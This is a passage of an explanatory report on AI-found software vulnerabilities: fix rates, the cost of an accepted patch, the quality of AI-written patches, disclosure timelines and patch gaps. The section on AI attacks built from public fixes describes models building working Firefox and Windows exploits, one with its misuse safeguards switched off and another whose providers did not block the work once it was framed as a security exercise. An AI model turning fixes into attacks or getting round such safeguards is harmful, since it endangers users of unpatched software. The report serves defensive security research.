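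VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, which would be a much lower fix rate of 0.6%. But the 37,966 findings are candidates, and Anthropic has not reported most of them to anyone. The 217 fixes come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists fewer fixes than the dashboard, probably because Anthropic withholds details until a finding's disclosure period ends.

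Patch the Planet's low rate is mainly due to a shortage of people to write patches, not to maintainers turning patches down. The program sends engineers to work on a project's code, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 37 of the engineers' patches in the first week or so. In early November, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 reported issues and 679 patches. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the patches (70%), and the other 207 were still open. The remaining 1,376 issues had no patch yet, even though the program exists to supply people to write them.

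### Why the rates are hard to compare

Lbath and colleagues class Project Zero, Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain as curated programs and the others in the table as bulk reporting. Checking and selecting reports before sending them may raise fix rates, but checking does not explain the gap between 25% and 94%. Security firms had checked the Anthropic reports that had the 25% fix rate. Trail of Bits engineers also reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it, according to OpenAI, and the projects had agreed to take part.

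Waiting time probably explains part of it. Suppose that reports arrive at a steady rate and maintainers fix every one after exactly 100 days. The fix rate would be 90% for a program that has run for 1,000 days but only 26% for one that has run for 136 days, because reports from the last 100 days would still be open. In early November, Patch the Planet had been public for about 136 days and had a fix rate of 23%.

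The reports Anthropic sent directly may be newer still. On 8 October the company opened OSS Scanner, the service that later sent curl 45 findings, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Any reports from the scanner were therefore less than four weeks old at the November count. A fairer comparison would allow the same amount of time for each report to be fixed, as the 90-day figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot do.

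The programs also reported very different numbers of flaws per project, from about 2.4 for FuzzingBrain to 7.5 for Anthropic and 29 for Patch the Planet. A high fix rate may only mean that a program reported few flaws, since a maintainer with time for two repairs can fix most of FuzzingBrain's reports but very few of Patch the Planet's. Patch the Planet had a lower fix rate than FuzzingBrain but led to more accepted patches per project, 6.6 compared with 1.4.

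The reports also differ in severity and validity. Maintainers may reasonably postpone fixing a minor flaw, and they have nothing to fix if a report is wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of the reports it sent directly to maintainers, and even the checked ones include some real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Timing also affects the comparison, because Project Zero's reports reached code owners before AI systems were sending them thousands more.

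Some fixes would have happened without the report. VulnCheck found several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the patch seemed to be older than the report. It also describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic now counts a flaw as patched only if the patch landed after its report, but the maintainer may still have been responding to someone else's report.

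Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from how each program delivers its reports.

### What an accepted fix costs

The cost model from Pesoli and colleagues, which the first section described in words, shows why cheaper scanning has not led to as many fixes as findings. The formula for the cost of an accepted fix is:

cost per fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

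Here G is the cost of generating candidates, and V is the cost of checking them and removing duplicates. R is the cost of packaging a repair, including the patch, its tests and an explanation. T is the cost of the recipient's triage, review and release work. N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that prove to be real vulnerabilities.

Suppose a scan costs $1,000 and produces 100 candidates. Checking them costs $10,000, and 20 are real. Packaging the repairs costs $8,000, and the maintainers spend $12,000 worth of time on them. The total is $31,000, or $1,550 per fix:

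| Stage | Total | Per fix |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $1,000 | $50 |
| Checking | $10,000 | $500 |
| Packaging the repair | $8,000 | $400 |
| Maintainers' work | $12,000 | $600 |

If the scan were free, each fix would still cost $1,500. A more accurate scanner would save more than a free one. If 90 of the 100 candidates were real, scanning and checking together would cost about $122 per fix instead of $550. But packaging and the maintainers' work would still cost $1,000 per fix, and the maintainers would have 90 flaws to handle instead of 20.

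The formula adds up costs that different people pay. A finder who sends all 100 candidates unchecked spends $1,000 and leaves the other $30,000 of work to the maintainers, who may be volunteers. The cost per fix is the same, but the finder has little reason to hold any back.

The formula also assumes that every real flaw gets fixed. If maintainers fix only five of the 20, the finder has still paid for scanning, checking and packaging all 20. That comes to $3,800 per fix, or $4,400 including the maintainers' $600. A finder with a low fix rate might therefore do better to spend less on scanning and more on helping maintainers with the flaws they already know about.

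GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects, an average of 16.5 per project. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the companies held back at least 95% of the findings. In the cost model, this moves most of the checking from the maintainers to two large companies that have the resources for it. The number of reports doesn't show how many of the 99 flaws the projects repair, which is the outcome that matters.

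### How an AI agent writes and tests a patch

A repair agent such as Google's CodeMender traces a crash to its cause, edits the code, then reruns the program on the file that crashed it and runs the project's tests. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the agent tries a different change. CodeMender and a system from Aisle also check that a patch removes the underlying cause and breaks nothing else, and discard patches that fail.

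A patch can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Suppose an agent adds the missing check to the photo viewer, so that it rejects any caption longer than 256 bytes. The 300-byte test file no longer crashes it. But if the program reads the length as a number that can be negative, an attacker can set the length in the file to −1. Since −1 is less than 256, the file passes the check, and the copying instruction may then treat −1 as a very large positive number. The program is still open to attack, and nobody will notice unless they test a negative length.

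A different patch might remove the flaw by rejecting every caption longer than 100 bytes, but the viewer would then refuse some photographs that it used to open. The project's tests would detect this problem only if one of them used a caption that long. Most tests check that a program does what its developers intended with the inputs they thought of, so they can miss the unexpected inputs that attackers look for.

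A second AI model can read the patch for mistakes that the tests miss. On one benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, such a model agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. That is useful for sorting patches, but a maintainer who merged everything the model approved would probably merge some bad patches.

### How often AI patches are right

Early AI repairs seldom worked. Google's first system for patching crashes found by fuzzers had a fix rate of 15%, according to Meta (2025). By October 2025, the AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. This shows that agents can write patches that maintainers accept, but the count omits failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

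In 2025, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, built systems that found and patched flaws in open-source programs. The organisers had planted many of the flaws. Planting flaws makes scoring easier because the organisers know what is wrong and what a repair has to change. Lbath and colleagues count such results only as supporting evidence, since planted flaws may differ from those in ordinary code.

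Off-by-1 Labs, the research team at password manager company 1Password, ran the most detailed test of AI patches in 2026, called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six vulnerabilities. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* lists them as flaws in Linux, Chrome, ActiveMQ, Spring AI, Exim and Gemini CLI.

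Hoodlet, who leads the lab, explains the choice in Bressers's interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026). The researchers wanted severe flaws that defenders would rush to fix. They also wanted flaws less than two months old, because a model may have seen the official fix for an older one during training. The models could still search for a fix online. According to Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, the researchers generated 6,480 patches and removed 400 because they caught the model retrieving information about an existing fix.

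1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26% of the remaining 6,080 patches removed the vulnerability without side effects. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but changed how the program behaved, while 49.3% left at least one way to attack the program open, 2.3% created a new security problem, and 2.2% did both. In total, about 54% failed as security fixes.

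The researchers considered more than a third of even the successful patches fragile, meaning that they did not fully fix the underlying problem. In one scenario, only about 17% of patches remained after the researchers excluded the fragile ones. They concluded that releasing an AI-written patch without human review does more harm than good on average.

In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, Hoodlet himself limits the 54% to situations "when complex patches are required". The typical fix for a syzbot bug, by comparison, changed five lines in one file. The study also covers only six vulnerabilities, and the models did much better on some than on others. With about a thousand attempts at each flaw, the average is precise for those six, but another six could produce a very different one.

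GPT-5.5 did much better on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, where it was one of two OpenAI models that repaired 81% to 84% of the flaws. An open-weight DeepSeek model repaired 80%. Some of those repairs may have been in the models' training data, and the benchmark's tests may miss the incomplete fixes that 1Password's researchers were looking for. Maintainers merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing Linux fixes to older versions of the kernel. That task is easier because a person has already worked out the repair.

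The best result comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which grew out of the company's work on its own security and takes flaws from discovery to a deployed fix. OpenAI had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes after release, according to Lbath and colleagues. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the system merges duplicates, tests whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and finds someone responsible for the code. Reviewers then receive a tested patch with evidence, and the system independently retests the fix after deployment.

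| Patches | Who or what judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in a benchmark | The benchmark's scoring | 80% to 84% repaired |
| Six recent, complex flaws | 1Password's researchers | 46% repaired, 26% without side effects |
| Patch the Planet | The projects' maintainers | 70% merged, the rest still open |
| Defense Factory, after tests and review | Experience after release | 0.53% withdrawn |

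The high and low figures can all be correct because they describe different stages. Suppose a model writes 100 patches and 46 of them work. If tests and reviewers accept all 46 and reject 53 of the 54 bad ones, the model has failed on 54% of its patches, but only one of the 47 accepted patches, or about 2%, is bad.

The 0.53% withdrawal rate also leaves out some mistakes, because people usually withdraw a fix when it breaks something they can see. The photo viewer that accepts a length of −1 would work normally, so nobody would have reason to withdraw its patch until an attack or a retest exposed the mistake. An OpenAI guide to building a similar system suggests measuring whether deployed fixes close security holes faster without breaking services. The withdrawal rate is better evidence about breakage than about whether the holes are closed.

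In the cost model, a cheap patch can raise the total cost. Suppose packaging a repair by hand costs $400, an AI draft costs $10, and recognising and rejecting a bad draft takes $200 worth of a maintainer's time. If 80% of drafts are good, drafting and rejection cost about $63 per good patch, well below the cost of doing it by hand. If only 26% are good, the maintainer rejects nearly three drafts for each good one, and the cost rises to about $607, above the cost of doing it by hand. AI patches are therefore likely to save work on routine flaws well before they do on complex ones, unless the finder filters out bad drafts before a maintainer sees them.

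### How long code owners take

So far, the large number of AI findings has not clearly changed how long companies take to fix a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, a program run by the security company Trend Micro, passes on outside researchers' findings to software companies and gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its published notices, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

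None of those notices credits an AI system, so the sample mainly shows whether other reports have waited longer since AI reports became common. The yearly figures show no increase. The median wait in the most recent quarter was 148 days, the longest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes, so the result may be due to chance or may be the first sign of a slowdown.

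A steady median repair time is weak evidence that companies are keeping up, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. If a company gets twice as many reports but still fixes the same number, its median may not change. The deadline probably also keeps the median steady, because a company with 120 days to release a fix has little reason to hurry, even if AI helps its developers write the patch in an hour.

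Google's Chrome team has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have come with better test files or described more urgent flaws, so the difference doesn't show that flaws reported with AI are easier to fix in general.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will usually give code owners 30 days before disclosing a flaw of high or critical severity and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90. The company argues that AI can help developers write fixes faster, and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It will still send a patch or workaround where possible, and will agree on a longer period for software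 that is hard to update. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

Thirty days is less than a third of the usual time at the Zero Day Initiative. If a code owner took 96 to 119 days to fix a severe flaw under the new policy, and Anthropic kept to the deadline, the details would be public for 66 to 89 days before the fix. Code owners may well work faster with less time, but a volunteer project with a long queue is less able to do so than Chrome. Anthropic has not always kept to its 90-day deadline. In mid-November, it had still not published some severe flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

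## From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects only the people who install it. During the patch gap, everyone else can be in more danger than before, because the published change shows attackers where the flaw was. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used.

In open-source software, the patch gap can open before users have anything to install, because developers often add a fix to the public code and release the new version later. Mozilla describes these changes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic studied 18 such fixes for Firefox in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026). The median wait between the public change and the release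 was 19 days, during which even careful users could not install the fix.

### How a curl fix reaches a computer

Many people may have to act before a fix in a widely used library reaches a user. For the flaw that the curl project rated high severity in October 2026, Stenberg promised to keep the details secret until the repaired version came out. He planned to warn paying customers and the Linux distributions, which assemble operating systems from thousands of separately written programs, before the release. A distribution has to add the fix to whichever version of curl it ships, test the result and publish it, and then the owner of each machine has to install it.

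Apple and Microsoft also include curl in their operating systems and decide for themselves when to update it. The first copy Apple shipped, in 2001, was about five months old. Stenberg says Apple has never used a very recent version but has mostly kept curl reasonably up to date.

Thousands of Windows applications also use libcurl, the part of curl that other programs can build on, and many install their own copy. A large US power company found one of these copies in a Windows system folder. Its security scanner had linked the file to several known vulnerabilities, and the company asked curl's developers to help replace it with the latest version. Stenberg had to refuse because only whoever built that file would know how to rebuild it, and a replacement built differently would probably crash the application. Although curl had published its fixes, the company still had to find out which application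 used the file and then get an update from that application's maker.

Other old copies can be harder to see than the power company's. Some application makers build libcurl into the program itself, as Microsoft does in Windows, which leaves no separate file for a scanner to check. A single computer may also hold several copies of different ages. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), a study of how patches spread, identified libraries that come with several applications as a separate threat, because someone who updates one application may still have the vulnerable library in another.

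### How long organisations take

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already used by attackers. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records to this work over four yearly reports, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

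Fully fixing a flaw is a strict standard, since an organisation that has patched 99 of its 100 affected machines presumably doesn't meet it. But these are also the flaws that most urgently need fixing, so organisations are probably slower with others. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI does not explain the decline. Instead, the typical organisation had more of these flaws to patch than a year earlier. The sharp rise in CVE records in 2026 is likely to add to that work.

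Long delays in installing fixes predate AI vulnerability finders. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) studied 82 million computers at 28,000 companies over about three years. It found that companies took over six months on average to patch 90% of machines for 12 applications that people run on their own computers. Companies patched faster than home users, but they were much slower to patch their server software than these applications.

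Companies varied widely around the averages. Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, a set of slides that appears to use the same data, compares companies with more than a thousand computers. The ten fastest patched 90% of their machines in under 10 days, while the ten slowest took 500 days. If both groups were installing much the same updates, most of the difference probably came from how they managed their machines.

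### What automatic updates change

Automatic updates remove the need for each user to decide to install a fix. Lbath and colleagues cite data from 8.4 million computers, in which silent automatic updates reached half the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. The data are more than ten years old, and modern systems can be much faster. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing company updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines. On day 11, it forces a restart on those that still need one.

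A simple model shows what this speed is worth. If the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the fix each day, and half of all machines have it after h days, then the share still exposed after t days is:

share exposed = 0.5^(t / h)

The last row of the table uses the pace at which 90% of machines would have the fix after seven days.

| Time until half the machines have the fix | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 30 days | Average exposure per machine |
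|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days | 98% | 60% | 59 days |
| 27 days | 97% | 46% | 39 days |
| About 2 days | 72% | Almost none | 3 days |

If attackers need a month to turn a fix into an attack, updating within days protects nearly everyone. If they need only a day, most machines are still exposed in all three cases. Even then, fast updates help, because attackers have an average of three days to reach each machine instead of 59. The model overstates how quickly the slowest machines are updated, since some never get the fix.

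Automation can also speed up the earlier step, in which an application's maker adopts a new version of a library. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automatically proposed security updates to their components, and only 3% of the updates stopped the program from building. Even so, most projects kept some outdated components.

Some machines cannot easily update themselves. Hospitals and factories may allow changes only during planned maintenance, and some devices run software that only the manufacturer can change. Updates for home routers and phones can take weeks or months to arrive. An automatic update can also spread a mistake to millions of machines, so many companies release updates in stages, which leaves the last group exposed for longest.

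### AI attacks built from public fixes

Turning a published fix into an attack used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI could do it before users installed the fix.

In the first, Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models the 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mythos Preview built working attacks for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Users had waited 18 days for the release containing that fix. The publicly available Opus 4.8 built two with its safeguards against misuse switched off. But the researchers tested the engine alone, without Firefox's closed-off process, so an attack on a real user would have needed at least one more flaw.

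The same study covered 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each started from an ordinary user account, so an attacker would first have needed access to one. The model also triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it, but companies that use these ratings to decide what to patch first may be relying on estimates of what human attackers can do.

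*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attacked the complete browser with its normal protections. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each came out. In every case, visiting a web page was enough for the attacker to read a file from the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours.

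The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, because Firefox's protections limited what an attacker could do with the first. The model found the second flaw itself. After Epoch AI reported it, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, which should make similar attacks harder.

No company that provided access to GLM 5.3 blocked the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise. A beginner might not be able to repeat it for $1,000, since the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment, cost over $100,000. The researchers spent about the same on Chrome and failed, but they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might work.

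Neither study tested whether an attacker could find victims and avoid detection. Criminals may already be trying this approach, since Google found an AI tool built to turn patches into attacks (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). But Lbath and colleagues found no sign so far that recorded attacks were starting sooner after disclosure.

### Fixes missing from older releases

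Some users install every update and still don't get the fix. Many projects support several versions at once, because customers may not want to move to a new version with new features. Suppose the photo viewer's developers are working on version 5 but still support version 4. If they add the length check only to version 5, users of version 4 remain exposed, while attackers can learn about the flaw from the public code.

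Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls these omissions "backport gaps", since backporting means copying a fix to an older version. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, an interview by Bressers (2026), Nisimi describes finding them in many well-known projects, including some with serious vulnerabilities. Nisimi puts the total "in the thousands", but that count comes from an automated search, and maintainers may not have confirmed most of the results.

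The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. They often had to choose by hand which versions needed the fix, and projects with few people tended to put new features first. Other projects had automated the copying, but their maintainers forgot to use the tool or it didn't work properly. Backporting can be a lot of work, as with curl's 55 extra patches in October. AI agents may be able to do much of it, since maintainers accepted all the backports that PortGPT submitted for the Linux kernel.

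### Secrecy before release

Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready works only if attackers cannot find it from what leaks out in the meantime. In August 2026 Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain software for the OCaml programming language, shared a security fix for discussion. About ten minutes later, according to Willison (2026), someone was probing Madhavapeddy's website for that kind of flaw. The discussion would normally take a few days, and a release within a week or two would be reasonable.

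Madhavapeddy then tested how little information an attacker would need, and AI agents found the flaw when told only roughly what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion that a rumour now seems to be enough, so open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. One maintainer's experience doesn't show how often this would work, but it suggests that even an announcement like curl's, which warned of a serious flaw a week early without giving details, could help an attacker who guesses where to look.

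Secrecy also fails when several people find the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should refuse to keep AI-found flaws secret, because they cannot know who else has used the same tool and said nothing. The Linux kernel's rules already treat such flaws as public. Private handling also takes extra work. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in a message in the same source that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

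Much of the secret period may pass before anyone starts on the fix. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported the PHP flaw mentioned in the first section on 24 August 2026. The flaw let an outsider take control of some websites without logging in. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the report after four weeks and released a fix after 58 days, on 21 October. Others found the same flaw during that time, which a quicker first response could have nearly halved.

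Epoch AI's researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is the opposite of the kernel's policy. As with curl's policy on minor flaws, the better choice depends on whether anyone else has already found the flaw, and a maintainer often can't tell. Keeping fixes private is also easier for Mozilla, which controls its own releases, than for the kernel, whose developers rely on public review and testing.

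### Shorter gaps and safer designs

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose fixes enter the public code at random times and each goes into the next release. A fix would wait about 15 days on average with monthly releases, and three and a half days with weekly ones. But even with weekly releases, about 93% of fixes would be public before their release for longer than the 12 hours that GLM 5.3 needed in its fastest attempt. Weekly releases therefore shorten the time in which an attack works, but usually don't prevent someone from building it. They also leave less time to test each fix. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much security improves with faster releases.

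Another approach is to make each flaw less useful to attackers. Chrome's Site Isolation runs different websites in separate processes, so a malicious page that takes over its own process has more trouble reading data from the user's bank. In the six months that Lbath and colleagues cite, reports of bugs that let one site reach another's data fell from nine to two. Those numbers are small, but Google also found that the design covered 94 such bugs from earlier years. This protection works before anyone knows about a particular flaw, so it does not depend on a quick patch.

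Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the photo viewer would normally stop with an error instead of writing the extra 44 bytes past its reserved space. The program might still crash, but the attacker could not use those bytes to take control. As Google moved Android towards such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider using memory-safe languages the best-supported of the 15 measures they reviewed. However, the evidence mainly concerns new code, and rewriting old code is slow.

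Removing code that few people need also helps. In one study, adapting the Linux kernel to a particular use removed 50% to 85% of the code that an attacker could try to reach. Unlike a patch, this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but it helps only users who can do without the removed features.

Nobody has tested these designs systematically against attackers who use AI. Epoch AI's experiment gives some reason for hope, because Firefox's protections forced the model to find a second flaw, and some reason for caution, because the model found one. For machines that cannot get updates, government guidance recommends keeping them apart from other networks, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well that works.

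## Whether attackers have gained or lost

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. If nobody would ever have noticed the photo viewer's missing length check, adding the check makes no user safer. The fix may even do harm during the patch gap, because attackers can learn from it about a flaw they did not know existed.

The benefit therefore depends on how much defenders' discoveries overlap with attackers'. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model from the first section, if a program has N flaws and attackers would find A of them, defenders who fix D flaws remove an average of A × D / N of the flaws attackers would have found. If attackers would find 10 flaws and defenders fix 100, the defenders remove an average of 5 of those 10 in a program with 200 flaws, but only 0.1 in a program with 10,000.

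### Whether flaws can run out

Researchers disagreed about this long before AI could find flaws. In 2005, Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea, and found no clear sign that mature software was running out of them. A year later, Ozment and Schechter reported that discoveries had declined in OpenBSD, an operating system its developers had audited for years. Lbath and colleagues, who cite both studies, consider the question open.

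Both results could be right, since few projects get audits like OpenBSD's. A decline in discoveries can also mean only that people have found most of the flaws their current methods can detect. Fuzzers find fewer new flaws over time for this reason, and a different method can then find flaws that are easy for it to detect.

Some practitioners expect the surge of 2026 to end once AI has searched the existing code. Tarreau, who helps handle the Linux kernel's security list, suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that the reports were "purging a long backlog". A reader, rgmoore (2026), agreed in a reply in *Significant raise of reports*, but added that the backlog would build up again unless developers checked new code just as thoroughly before merging it.

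Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued in July in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that fixing flaws one at a time is the wrong response to a surge of them. Gaynor once helped a team with an old program in which every database query let outsiders insert their own commands. The team wrote one safe function, switched every query to it instead of reviewing each one, and added an automatic check that rejected any new code that avoided it. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back.

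Repairs of this kind reduce N itself in the formula. If 900 of a program's 1,000 flaws have the same cause, one change can remove all 900, including those nobody has found. Gaynor says such repairs are possible for all of the top three causes of flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, and for six of the top ten. Overwhelmed maintainers may not have time for large changes. To make time, Gaynor proposes temporarily accepting somewhat slower fixes for individual flaws, which is risky if attackers are finding the same ones.

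So far there is little sign that flaws are running out. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, found no fall in the number of bugs that curl was fixing in April, though he called data from a single project "super weak". Lbath and colleagues counted new reports of high or critical flaws that were at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. Most of that rise followed the general rise in CVE records, but old flaws' share of the total also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of others, so the figures describe a small part of all software.

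Attackers had at least ten years to find each of these flaws. Any they missed might have taken them many more years to find with the same methods, in which case a fix would have been worth little. Fixes are worth more now that attackers can also search with AI.

### How similar models raise rediscovery

The older estimate, from the US research organisation RAND, is that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities in a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day disclosure period is about 1.4%. If ten times as many people searched, each as likely as before to find the flaw, the chance would rise to about 14% in 90 days and 44% in a year.

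The number of people searching for flaws seems to have grown. In 2026, 70% of the credits in CVE records went to people or groups who had never received one before, compared with 51% in 2025. Many of them probably use the same few models, which matters more than their number. Suppose a model finds an easy flaw in half of its runs and a difficult one in 1% of its runs. If nine other people each run the model once, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 99.8% for the easy flaw and under 9% for the difficult one.

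This fits the earlier evidence that about three-quarters of the DeepSeek model's finds turned up again in its second run, and that kernel developers get duplicate reports every day. Slashdot quotes Torvalds complaining that handling AI-found bugs on a private list makes the duplication worse, because reporters cannot see each other's reports.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, concludes that maintainers no longer owe reporters special treatment. Valsorda used to lead the Go programming language's security team, and taught new members that a private report was a favour because it gave them rare knowledge and time to prepare a fix. Now attackers and maintainers can both ask a model to find flaws. Valsorda quotes another maintainer who says that projects can ban someone who sends slop, because somebody else will soon send a better report of the same flaw.

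Rediscovery makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret and more useful to fix it. If attackers and defenders run the same model and it finds the same 100 flaws for both, a defender who fixes all 100 leaves the attackers with none, even if the program contains thousands more. In practice the overlap is incomplete, and an attacker can use a different model to look for flaws the defender's model missed.

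### What happened at the Project Glasswing companies

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure whether finding more flaws has hurt attackers. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied 13 large US organisations that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself. Twelve had access from the launch in April 2026, and IBM joined in May.

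Mosk compared these organisations with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Comparing them only before and after the launch would have attributed to the model everything else that changed in 2026, such as improvements in other AI tools. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the group without access from the change in the group with it, and assumes that both would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

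The Glasswing organisations disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities each per month in the six months before the launch and 116 in the six months after it, a fourfold increase. The Chinese companies together went from 157 a month to 193, a 1.2-fold increase. Dividing the first increase by the second leaves a rise of about 3.2 times that the Chinese trend does not explain.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, about 2.2 times, because it weights every organisation equally, which keeps Google and Microsoft from dominating the result. This estimate amounts to about 36 additional disclosures per organisation each month. The two groups' trends had not clearly differed before the launch, and the same calculation for an imaginary launch a year earlier showed no effect.

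High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, and vulnerabilities that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash can confirm.

Mosk found no slowdown in how quickly Glasswing companies fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still typically shipped fixes for these companies' flaws within a day of publication. But these measurements leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed, and there may be many. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month from all 13 organisations.

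Some of the benefit may have spread to other software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws as those researchers in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They apparently moved to software where they faced less competition. Some of the decline may predate the launch, because their reports were already drifting downwards in 2025.

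### Why the share fell but the number did not

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing organisations' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. Mosk also made the comparison with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel:

| Change at Glasswing organisations | Compared with Chinese companies | Compared with 26 other large companies |
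|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within a month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, possibly by chance |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, possibly by chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited at disclosure | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
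| Number exploited | Too few cases for a full comparison | No clear change |

The last row is the most important. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. If companies then disclose 2,800 flaws and attackers still use 14, the share falls to 0.5%, although nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk calls this dilution. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing organisations disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months.

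The way people find flaws also lowers the share. More than half of the exploited flaws at these organisations were already under attack when they became public, and they often became public because somebody had noticed the attack. Scanning old code finds flaws that no attack has revealed, and attackers were not using most of those.

The steady number is still good news in one respect, because publishing so many more flaws could have given attackers many more to use, and there is no sign that it did. But the numbers are small, and Mosk's margin of error for exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 40%. Any drop in attacks may also take longer to appear, since before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

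### Weaknesses in the comparison

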